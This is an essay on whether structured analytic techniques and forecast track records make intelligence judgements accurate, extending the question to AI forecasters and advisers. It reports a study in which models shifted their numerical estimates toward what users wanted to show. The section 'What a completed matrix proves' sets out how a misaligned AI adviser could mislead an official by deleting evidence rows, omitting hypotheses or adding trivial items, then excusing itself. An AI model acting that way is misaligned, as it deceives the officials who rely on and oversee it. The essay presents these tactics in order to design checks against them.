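David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested whether ACH makes judgements more accurate. They recruited 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, and randomly assigned half of them to use ACH. These analysts had just taken their organisation's ACH course. The others took it after the experiment and could approach the problem however they liked.

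The analysts read about a detained man from Zuma, an invented region with four tribes that made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of its population. They learned how common each of 12 attributes was in each tribe, such as being employed or speaking a certain language. The man had six attributes and lacked the other six. The analysts estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The researchers had given them all the figures needed to calculate the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule, so they could compare the analysts' answers with the correct ones.

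In the results, published in 2018, the analysts who used ACH were slightly less accurate than those who did not. They were better at judging which attributes were informative, but that did not improve their answers. Their probabilities were also less coherent. Two of the tribes were hostile, so the probability that the man was hostile should have equalled the sum of the probabilities for those two tribes. People tend to assign the parts a higher total probability than the whole, and the ACH group made this error more often than the control group.

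Simple statistics helped much more. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the mean error fell by 61%. This did not require the analysts to reason differently. An agency could do the same with any probabilities its analysts write down, if several of them answer the same question.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined how the same 50 analysts had reached their answers. Those who used ACH did not follow all of its steps, and they were less likely than the control group to use the tribes' shares of the population. The evidence on confirmation bias was mixed. Both papers describe one experiment, so treating them as two failures of ACH would count the same evidence more than once, as officials did with Curveball's reports.

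Martha Whitesmith reported in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people received evidence in an intelligence scenario. In a 2020 experiment, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin compared ACH with a procedure that took people through Bayes' rule in steps, and found that neither made participants' judgements more accurate. Bayes' rule gives the right answer in the border example, but people who have to supply the numbers themselves may still go wrong.

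In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), the researchers expected to find a bias towards guilt that ACH might reduce. Participants instead gave more weight to evidence of innocence, whether or not they used ACH, so there was no such bias to correct. Those using ACH also failed to apply it properly. These experiments therefore arguably tested ACH done badly, but the British analysts had come straight from their employer's own course, and if they skipped steps, busier colleagues probably do too.

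### Two kinder reviews

Stephen Coulthart judged ACH more favourably in his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. From a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, he judged that there was moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. In a 2017 article he again rated ACH as effective and its evidence base as highly credible. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami called that conclusion unwarranted.

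The disagreement is mainly about what counts as success. Most of the ACH studies available to Coulthart had tested whether it reduced confirmation bias, and almost none had measured the accuracy of people's probabilities. A less biased analyst may well be more accurate, because doubt helps if she was overconfident, but it will make her less accurate if she was already too cautious. Coulthart's article also appeared before the experiments of 2018 and 2019.

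In two controlled experiments published by the Joint Military Intelligence College in 2000, analysts tested hypotheses in a structured way. Their accuracy improved markedly in one experiment and hardly at all in the other.

Even Coulthart's findings count against a central part of ACH. He found that weighing evidence by its importance seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and his own small experiment with 21 graduate students supported this. The border example shows why, since the analyst went wrong by counting marks instead of weighing each item's importance.

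*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, RAND, 2016) is often read as support for structured techniques. It examined 63 reports by the CIA, the DIA and the National Intelligence Council. The 18 that showed signs of a structured technique generally covered a wider range of outcomes. Most of the others assumed that current trends would continue.

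We can learn little about ACH from this, because none of the 18 reports is described as using it. Ten used alternative scenarios, and the rest used techniques such as brainstorming, lists of warning signs or a check of key assumptions. Analysts might have used ACH without mentioning it, but nearly all the CIA reports included notes on their research design, so this is unlikely for most of them. The reviewers also did not check whether the reports turned out to be right. The analysts chose when to use a technique, and may have done so because the question already had several plausible answers. Artner and colleagues describe the review as a pilot and say that its findings do not apply to intelligence reports in general.

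The difference between considering more outcomes and predicting the right one matters for scenarios as well. Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that in two experiments people who developed scenarios made less accurate predictions. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson answered that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which will happen. That is a fair defence of scenarios, but it isn't evidence that they make estimates more accurate.

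Devil's advocacy, in which one person argues against the group's view whether or not she believes what she says, has a similarly mixed record. Coulthart found that conflict tends to improve analysis. But the academic studies that RAND cites found that a devil's advocate does not necessarily make a group re-examine its assumptions, and sometimes leaves it more confident in its original view. A group that has answered an assigned critic may feel it has dealt with the objections, even if a colleague who really disagreed would have pressed them harder.

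### The case that practitioners make

Many practitioners defend ACH for reasons that the experiments barely test. Heuer recommended it for controversial questions because the matrix leaves an audit trail showing what the analyst considered and how she reached her judgement. A colleague who disagrees can point to the cell they would mark differently. In 2002, such a record might have focused the argument over Iraq's aluminium tubes on whether they matched the dimensions of a rocket, rather than on the agencies' reputations.

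Practitioners also value the method for provoking ideas. The British experiment could not test this, because the researchers gave the analysts all four tribes and all 12 attributes. In real work, analysts have to think of the hypotheses themselves, and the agencies' worst mistake over Iraq was arguably that almost nobody thought of the true one. ACH might help analysts think of more hypotheses, but no experiment described here shows that it does, and an analyst who finds every item consistent with two familiar hypotheses has no particular reason to think of a third.

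Some offices told RAND that they use structured techniques widely on hard questions for senior readers, with good results. Heuer and Pherson argued that a technique has "face validity" if it addresses a known flaw in human thinking and seems to work. But analysts who have spent hours filling in a matrix may feel surer of their answer whether or not the work improved it. Analysts' satisfaction with a technique is poor evidence of accuracy unless someone later compares their answers with what happened.

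Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one US agency, and one in three said they never used the techniques. Almost everyone RAND interviewed said that many analysts find them too slow, though Coulthart found no significant link between time pressure and use. An AI system could fill in a large matrix in seconds, which would resolve the complaint about speed but not the others.

### Structured techniques in AI systems

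*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the techniques help language models come up with hypotheses. Its benchmark, HypoArena, contains 988 cases from fields such as biomedicine, finance and accident investigation. The researchers used AI agents to remove the conclusions from finished documents, such as official accident reports, while keeping the facts. A model then had to propose explanations worth investigating.

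Fifteen models worked through the cases twice, first answering directly and then with a choice of 12 techniques adapted from Heuer and Pherson's handbook, including ACH and devil's advocacy. Another AI model compared the answers in pairs, judging each pair in both orders so that neither answer benefited from coming first. The researchers converted these verdicts into ratings like those used in chess.

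With the techniques, nine of the 15 models rose in the ratings and six fell. Kimi K2.5 gained the most, at 88 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost the most, at 58. The average change was less than one point. Stronger models were no more likely to benefit than weaker ones.

Results differed by field. Of the 15 models, 12 improved in accident investigation, the closest of the six fields to intelligence work, but 13 got worse in biomedicine. This is possibly because the accident cases required several hypotheses and the biomedical cases only one, so techniques that generate alternatives were more useful in the accident cases. In some of the runs that Zhong and colleagues inspected, models developed several good explanations while using the techniques and then left most of them out of the final answer.

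Models in HypoArena could choose which techniques to use, so it does not test ACH in isolation. A high rating also does not mean that a hypothesis is true, because the AI judge assessed qualities such as insight, breadth and support from the facts, and did not check answers against the official cause of the accident. Human experts who judged 1,500 of the comparisons ranked the models almost exactly as the AI judge did, which is good evidence that the judge and the experts prefer similar hypotheses. However, the experts did not know the true answers either, and were choosing the more convincing of two hypotheses.

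### Pressure towards a conclusion

Analysts often know which conclusion their readers want. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested whether knowing this changes what AI systems conclude from the same evidence. They invented price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged, and chose how much the mergers affected prices. By the end of the period, the mergers had raised prices by about 8.3% in three departments and not at all in three others, or roughly 4.2% on average.

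Fourteen models analysed the data by writing and running code. Some prompts asked them to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. Others said "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" or the reverse. The researchers repeated each request up to 30 times and ran the test again with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for 2,160 responses in all.

The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt were often the easiest to sway. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. Their estimates moved away from the truth, so the change was not only in tone.

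The pressure sometimes affected the choice of method too. A good analysis had to account for prices rising gradually after a merger. Few models did this, and those that did were mostly advanced models whose user wanted to find a price rise. Accounting for a gradual rise is correct, but it also makes the effect look larger. A reviewer who saw only that analysis would have found nothing wrong with the method, and could not have known that the model might have skipped this step for a different user.

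Allen and Peterson argue that a model could present the findings sympathetically without changing the numbers. This is their reply to the objection that the models were being helpful, because a user who says "I want to show" is asking for an argument. Their sample of fourteen models is too small to establish a general trade-off between accuracy and firmness, and a statistical exercise with a known answer differs from an intelligence question. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

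The study suggests a practical check that ACH does not provide. An agency can ask a system the same question neutrally and then with a hint in each direction, and compare the answers. If they differ, the hints have affected the judgement. This should catch a system that tries to please whoever is asking, but not a misaligned system with its own aim, which could give the same false answer every time.

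### What a completed matrix proves

An official who receives a completed matrix from an AI adviser can check whether the ranking follows from the marks and ask an expert whether the marks are reasonable. These checks are worth doing if the adviser is honest but fallible. A rocket specialist who read a matrix on Iraq's tubes could have noticed that it had no row for the rocket's dimensions.

She cannot tell from the matrix whether the adviser left something out on purpose. In the border example, suppose that a misaligned adviser wants to hide the coming attack. It deletes the row about fuel depots and leaves the other three exactly as they were. The official distrusts the ACH count and uses Bayes' rule instead:

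H1: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144

H2: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18

P(H1) = 0.144 ÷ (0.144 + 0.18) ≈ 44%

The omission has lowered the estimated chance of an attack from 59% to 44%, although none of the figures she can see has been falsified. If she discovered the deletion, the adviser could say that fuel depots are consistent with both hypotheses and that it was following step 4.

Leaving out a hypothesis is even more effective. ACH ranks only the hypotheses on the list, so if the true one is missing, a false one will rank first. An adviser can also add trivial evidence. An item with a probability of 0.45 under H1 and 0.5 under H2 hardly separates the two, but under the cut-off in the example it counts as a full mark against H1. Adding ten such items would make the attack seem much less likely while making the matrix look more thorough.

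An agency can make these tricks harder by dividing up the work. One team could list the hypotheses before the adviser sees the question, and another could choose the evidence from the original files. The agency could also require the adviser to keep every deleted row and record why it was deleted. These measures help only if someone other than the adviser can read the files. If an AI system has searched a million intercepted messages and passed on forty, the matrix contains only those forty, but the official needs to know about the rest too.

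## Scoring the forecasts of Canada's intelligence analysts

An official can judge an adviser by comparing what it said about past questions with what happened, even without seeing the files it read or left out. Intelligence agencies rarely keep the records this requires, but one Canadian office kept them for about six years.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For N forecasts with probabilities f and outcomes o:

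Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an analyst makes five forecasts:

| Event | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ceasefire collapses | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| A president wins re-election | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| A minister resigns | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| A border closes | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
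| A state invades its neighbour | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The gaps add up to 0.61, so her score is 0.61 ÷ 5 = 0.122.

A score also depends on how predictable the events were, so statisticians split it into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

To calculate them, group the forecasts by stated probability. Let b be the share of all the events that happened. For each group of n forecasts, let p be the stated probability and h the share that happened. Then:

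Uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Discrimination = (1/N) × Σ n(h − b)²

Calibration error = (1/N) × Σ n(p − h)²

In the example, three of the five events happened, so b is 0.6. Both of the events at 80% happened, one of the two at 40% did, and the one at 10% did not:

Uncertainty = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

Discrimination = [2(1 − 0.6)² + 2(0.5 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)²] ÷ 5 = 0.14

Calibration error = [2(0.8 − 1)² + 2(0.4 − 0.5)² + (0.1 − 0)²] ÷ 5 = 0.022

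These give 0.24 − 0.14 + 0.022 = 0.122, as before. With only five forecasts, the values of the parts are mostly due to luck, and a real test needs hundreds.

Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. If three of five events happened, an analyst who had given each a 60% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't show which events to expect. An analyst who had given 60% to the three that happened and 40% to the other two would have perfect discrimination, but she would be poorly calibrated because she could have been far more confident.

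### From reports to a scorecard

Alan Barnes directed the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for the Canadian government. He gave his analysts a fixed set of terms, each with a numerical equivalent, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain". David Mandel, who did the statistics for the study, wrote in Policy Options that the division recorded these numbers internally but left them out of its finished reports.

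Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined reports that 15 analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. They found 3,881 judgements and narrowed them down:

- 2,315 were unconditional forecasts.
- 1,943 of these had a numerical probability. The rest used words such as "could" or "might", which the division thought too vague for a number.
- 1,562 of the numerical forecasts had a clear outcome.
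- 1,514 remained after the researchers removed 30 forecasts by teams and 18 with missing information.

One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two experts from outside the division judged whether the forecast events had happened. They divided the forecasts between them, but both judged 50 of them as a check and agreed on 90% of these.

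The final set contains 39% of the 3,881 original judgements. About a quarter of the originals explained past or current events, as an attribution does. Another 15% were conditional forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y is likely", which a minister needs when choosing what to do. The researchers scored neither kind, so their results are at best indirect evidence about attributions and recommendations.

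### Good forecasts, stated too cautiously

The Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074. Their uncertainty was 0.240, the same as in the five-forecast example, and their discrimination was 0.182, so they explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 58% in the example. Excluding a few forecasts of exactly 50%, 94% gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. In Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, even the best forecasters explained only about 20% of the variation.

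Calibration was also good, with an error of 0.016, equivalent to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points. Most of the error came from underconfidence. Events the analysts called likely happened more often than they had said, and events they called unlikely less often. Tetlock's experts, by contrast, had been overconfident. Mandel and Barnes regard underconfidence as the lesser fault in intelligence work, because an overconfident analyst is wrong more often than her readers expect.

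Senior analysts, generally those with more than four years in the office, were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. If we pick one event that happened and one that did not, the chance that the forecasts gave the first a higher probability was about 95% for senior analysts and 91% for junior ones. It was 97% for questions that the researchers' coders rated as easier and 91% for harder ones.

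Seniority had no effect on underconfidence, but analysts were more underconfident about harder questions and about those that mattered more to policymakers. Underconfidence about hard questions is unusual, since people tend to be overconfident about them. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious when they have to defend important judgements to managers and sceptical readers.

An agency that knows its analysts are underconfident can correct their forecasts afterwards. The researchers raised the odds of each forecast to the power of 2.2, which turns a 75% chance (odds of 3 to 1) into about 92% (odds of 11 to 1). They then rounded the results to the division's own scale, which cut the typical gap from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But they had chosen the power to fit these same forecasts, and they advised other agencies not to copy the correction without studying their own records.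 The rounded version also changes every 10% to 0%. That improves the average, but it could remove a government's reason to prepare for an invasion when a 10% chance might sensibly have led it to do so.

### Forecasts that nobody could score

In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) extended the research to 3,622 forecasts, translating the analysts' verbal terms into numbers. They could not code 1,609 of the forecasts (44%), and they urged analysts to avoid imprecise language. As before, the 2,013 they could code had very good calibration and discrimination but were underconfident.

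The uncodable forecasts leave the office's overall record very uncertain. If 94% of the codable forecasts pointed the right way, as in the earlier study, about 1,892 were correct, or 52% of the total. That figure would rise to 97% if all the uncodable forecasts were also right, and stay at 52% if they were all wrong. Many of them were probably neither right nor wrong, because a statement that tensions "could rise" is compatible with almost anything.

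Mandel and Barnes tested the effect of treating each uncodable forecast as 50%, and the full set still did much better than various guessing strategies. In a similar check in 2014, treating "could" and "might" as 50% worsened the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.097. These tests are reasonable if analysts used vague words because they did not know the answer. But a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so this method cannot reveal a bad mistake. If some readers took "could" as a firm warning, the forecasts may have misled them more than you would think from the score.

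Vagueness may also hide the analysts' weakest work. If they write precisely only when they are sure, the forecasts that can be scored will be better than the rest. This can happen without intent to deceive, though a misaligned adviser could also do it on purpose. Anyone who relies on a track record should ask what share of the adviser's judgements it covers.

*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about a decade of this research and found that the forecasts were accurate and underconfident whether or not the analysts had attached numbers to them. The review reused data from the earlier studies, so it does not independently confirm their results. Its new analysis found that the forecasts became substantially less accurate if readers relied on their own interpretations of the verbal terms. The division's finished reports contained no numbers,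 so the score of 0.074 measures the accuracy of what the analysts meant, and officials may have understood something less accurate.

### The cost of vague probabilities

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. They privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy thought this meant the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* before measuring how much vague language reduces accuracy.

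The researchers used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments funded by the US intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. The forecasters had given exact percentages. The researchers divided the scale into ranges that matched common ways of expressing uncertainty, then rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its range. With two ranges, for example, every forecast became 25% or 75%. A reader learns about as much from "we judge", which implies only that something is more likely than not. The table shows how much this rounding increased the Brier score on average.

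| Forecasters | Original score | Seven official terms | Three confidence levels | "We judge" (two ranges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2%) | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The best forecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding because they could tell a small chance from a tiny one. If a superforecaster gives 2% to an event that does not happen, her squared gap is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 25% raises the gap to 0.0625. Starting scores close to zero inflate the largest percentages in the table, but even the median increase for superforecasters was 142% with two ranges.

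Most forecasters lose very little accuracy by using the seven terms in Directive 203, provided readers take each term to mean the middle of its official range. They lose much more by using confidence levels and "we judge", and the 2002 estimate on Iraq relied on both. Friedman and colleagues observe that many analysts seem to use confidence and probability interchangeably, although confidence is not supposed to express probability.

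Critics of numerical forecasts argue that world politics is too complex for such precision, or that only mathematically minded analysts can achieve it. Friedman and colleagues found that practice and an hour's training in probability predicted who benefited from precision, while education and numerical ability did not once they took account of forecasting skill. Their evidence comes only from volunteers forecasting future events, on average 76 days before the question closed, so it does not show how precisely an analyst can judge who carried out an attack.

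Agencies that do not record numerical probabilities cannot easily recover them later. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, asked five analysts to read US intelligence reports and infer the probabilities they implied. The inferred probabilities had a Brier score of 0.252, slightly worse than always saying 50%. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, argues that the test mainly measured the readers' skill. Their average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and those who made better forecasts of their own also inferred more accurate ones from the reports. The test therefore cannot show whether the American reports were better or worse than the Canadian ones.

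### Does rigour go with accuracy?

Directive 203 holds analysts accountable mainly for how they work. If rigorous work produces accurate forecasts, officials who cannot check a forecast's outcome could judge it by the rigour of the analysis instead. *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025) tested whether it does, using 105 reports from a training course for analysts in the Dutch armed forces. The trainees had used public sources to answer real security questions.

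The researchers rated each report on seven of the directive's nine standards, for up to 21 points. One of the seven concerns the accuracy of judgements. They left out the part of it about whether the judgement was correct, so that the rigour score would not depend on how the forecasts turned out. They then searched news archives to find out what had happened.

The average report scored only 8.2 points for rigour. More rigorous reports tended to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36 (negative because lower Brier scores are better). This relationship is modest, with rigour accounting for roughly 13% of the variation in the accuracy rankings. The link was stronger when the researchers compared forecasts in the right direction with those in the wrong direction, but about a quarter of the successful forecasts came from reports with poor rigour.

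Another 25 forecasts gave events an "even chance", but only 28% of those events happened, so "unlikely" would have been a better answer on average. The reports behind these forecasts were less rigorous than those behind successful ones. Trainees may have used 50% to avoid committing themselves, which the Canadian analysts seldom did.

Some standards had no clear relationship with the Brier score, including those on describing sources, separating facts from assumptions and considering alternatives, which is also the main purpose of the analysis of competing hypotheses. These standards may still be worth keeping, because a reader who knows the sources can look for mistakes herself.

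The study does not show that making analysts more rigorous would make them more accurate, because an able trainee may both write a more careful report and make better forecasts. The ratings are also uncertain. Two raters agreed well on ten test reports and then divided up the rest, although Marcoci and colleagues had advised three raters for each report. Manger and van der Weide suggest that the American standards may not suit Dutch reports, and that the even-chance calls may have weakened the correlation. An official can reasonably treat rigour as weak evidence of accuracy when an honest analyst wrote the report, but a misaligned adviser could be rigorous everywhere except where it wanted to mislead.

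### Were the Canadian questions too easy?

In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) welcomed the Canadian study but doubted that its questions were hard enough to support comparisons with earlier research. For more than half of the forecasts, the squared gap between forecast and outcome was 0 or 0.01, meaning the analysts had been certain or nearly certain, and right. About 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year, whereas many in Tetlock's 2005 study covered five years or more. The experts in that study were also anonymous, while the Canadian analysts had to answer for their judgements.

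Mandel and Barnes used two tests in their 2017 study to answer the objection that easy questions had produced the good results. They found that key judgements were as accurate as the rest, and that forecasts of 5% or less and 95% or more had worse discrimination than less certain ones. If the objection were right, the most certain forecasts should have done best.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. The analysts also could not have scored well by giving every forecast the same probability, because an uncertainty of 0.240 means that the events split roughly 60 to 40 between happening and not happening. They might still have done well by predicting little change, because some of the "events" were things not happening, such as a candidate not being elected. Evenly split questions can also be easy if most of the answers are obvious to a specialist. The only way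 to find out how hard the questions were is to give the same ones to several forecasters. The best teams in the Good Judgment Project's tournament achieved Brier scores similar to the Canadian ones over similar periods, but on different questions. Mandel wrote in Policy Options that he distrusted both those who claimed a clear victory for intelligence analysts and those who tried to explain the results away.

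The short time limit is harder to answer. The dates the 2002 estimate gave for when Iraq might have a nuclear weapon, 2007 to 2009, were more than four years away. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that accuracy fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on topics where experts had no advantage even in shorter-range forecasts. A record of six-month forecasts therefore gives limited support to a five-year forecast.

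Hindsight may also have affected the scoring, because the coders rated each question's difficulty after the events, when a surprising outcome can seem obvious. Tetlock and Mellers recommend rating difficulty in advance, though they admit this is hard because it means predicting how unpredictable something will be. The outcome judgements are more trustworthy, since most concerned whether a definite event had happened. Even so, the two experts disagreed on 10% of the forecasts they both judged, which is higher than the share of the analysts' forecasts that pointed the wrong way (about 6%). Some of the disagreements may have concerned ambiguous cases that the main analysis left out.

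One advantage of the Canadian record is that Canada can rarely change what happens in the Middle East or Africa, so heeding a warning rarely prevents the event it predicts. A similar record for American analysts would be harder to interpret, because their government acts on their forecasts with far more force.

### One missed war

The Brier score gives the same weight to a minister's resignation as to a war. If the Canadian analysts had made one more forecast, giving a 0% chance to a war that then broke out, their average would have risen from 0.074 to about 0.075. Tetlock and Mellers make the same point about an analyst whose only mistake is to miss World War III. The score also treats false alarms and missed events as equally bad, though a government usually suffers more from an unexpected attack than from an unnecessary alert.

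The researchers partly addressed this by rating the importance of each question, and they found that discrimination was no worse on the more important ones. But a question can matter to policymakers without being about something as rare or grave as a war. The study period included the start of the Arab uprisings, and an average over 1,514 forecasts cannot show whether the analysts predicted them.

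Scoring more forecasts about wars would only slowly reveal how accurate an adviser is. If she gives a 2% chance to each of 50 possible wars and none breaks out, her record looks perfect. But if the true chance of each war was 5%, there was still about an 8% chance that none would break out. The absence of a war also doesn't prove that the danger was small. Tetlock and Mellers imagine a forecast about a fatal clash between China and Japan in the East China Sea. If no clash occurs by the deadline, the forecaster who gave it a low probability gets the better score, even if the two navies were one nervous officer's decision away from fighting. An agency could give such forecasts more weight, but its record would then depend heavily on luck in a handful of cases.

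## Track records of AI forecasters

An AI system could produce in a day as many scoreable forecasts as Canada's analysts produced in almost seven years (1,514). The start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars for a forecast that takes ten minutes, whereas a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). An agency could therefore build a far longer track record for an AI adviser than any human has, although it would still have to wait to see whether the predicted events happened before scoring the forecasts.

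### AI systems catch up with the best humans

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), measures how well AI systems predict future events. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where a crowd has already estimated a probability. *ForecastBench* (2024) reported that superforecasters beat the best language models. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

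The human forecasts in this comparison come from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024, so FRI has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. FRI admits that this estimate grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams, and hardly updated their answers. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services.

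AI systems on ForecastBench may not be forecasting at all. The benchmark shows entrants the market's probability, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market and found 442 significantly less accurate. None was demonstrably more accurate after correcting for multiple comparisons. The Forecasting Research Institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market's probability and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the market's probability would have scored 70.9.

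The superforecasters also saw the market's figure, so showing it to the AI forecasters does not make the comparison unfair. But an agency that asks about a secret weapons programme has no market figure to show its adviser, so ForecastBench's market scores may overstate how well the adviser would do on such a question.

The forecasting site Metaculus prevents bots from copying its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, by hiding their answers. It compares a team of ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots score

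100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

A score below zero means the Pros did better. The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, which means they gave the actual outcomes roughly 18% less probability than the Pros did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports averages of −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant, but the two teams may still differ, because the spring comparison used only 99 questions and had a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37 (*FutureEval Spring Results*). A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, so adding more bots did not help.

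On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang had built the AI in less than 150 hours. Other AIs came second and fifth. The cup covers only four months, and its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results.

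The best AI systems are therefore probably about as accurate as the best humans on public questions that resolve within months. Much less is known about their accuracy on the conditional questions behind a recommendation, such as how sanctions would change the chance of an invasion. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), FRI found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. FRI is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study forecasts about the effects of decisions. Unlike in a real crisis, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

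### Why the answers must come after training

Waiting for events is slow, so developers often use backtesting, which means testing a model on questions whose answers are already known. A model trained on text written after the events may have memorized those answers. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.20 on questions whose outcomes it hasn't memorized, but it has memorized the outcomes of a quarter of the test questions. It will score 0 on that quarter and 0.15 on the whole test, but 0.20 on new questions.

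Telling the model to ignore what it learned later does not solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that language models cannot reliably tell which of their knowledge dates from after the cut-off. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know.

Answers can also leak through a search engine. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search restricted to earlier dates that still returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article was relevant to the query only because rioters attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Its appearance in the results could give a forecaster a clue about the attack, even if nothing the forecaster read mentioned it.

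Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a tester in 2026 asks whether a certain leader will leave office before 2030, and says the answer is already known. The answer must be yes, because nobody could know it was no until 2030. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* therefore recommends using only questions for which the tester could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test.

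These problems weaken several early claims that AI had matched human forecasters. In one backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, a model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952. But the researchers had recalibrated only the model's forecasts, which scored 0.0999 without that adjustment. A critic found that the result did not hold on other questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a more careful system, which scored 0.108 in a backtest against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers estimated that leaks affected 1.65% of its search results. They also ran a live test, but 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market forecast better.

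A live record has a different weakness because it covers only one version of a system. Developers replace their models often, so a model that makes a five-year forecast will probably be out of use before anyone can score it. Keeping the old model in use isn't a good solution either. In a test that the Metaculus review cites, models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged.

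### What a clean record proves

Suppose that an adviser has a mean Brier score of 0.100 over 200 live questions. It then gives a 2% chance to a disaster, and the disaster happens. The squared gap is (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604, so the new mean is

(200 × 0.100 + 0.9604) ÷ 201 ≈ 0.104

The average hardly changes, as in the Canadian example of a missed war, but Metaculus's logarithmic score penalizes the miss more heavily. If the adviser gave the disaster 2% and a rival with the same forecasts on the first 200 questions gave it 40%, the adviser's score relative to the rival's would be 100 × ln(0.02 ÷ 0.40) ≈ −300 on that question, or about −1.5 averaged over all 201. That gap is larger than the one between bots and Pros in either 2026 tournament, but it appears only after the disaster.

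An official who cares mainly about disasters might count serious failures instead. Suppose that the adviser has handled 300 comparable cases without one. If it fails at a rate p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, she sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

She can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

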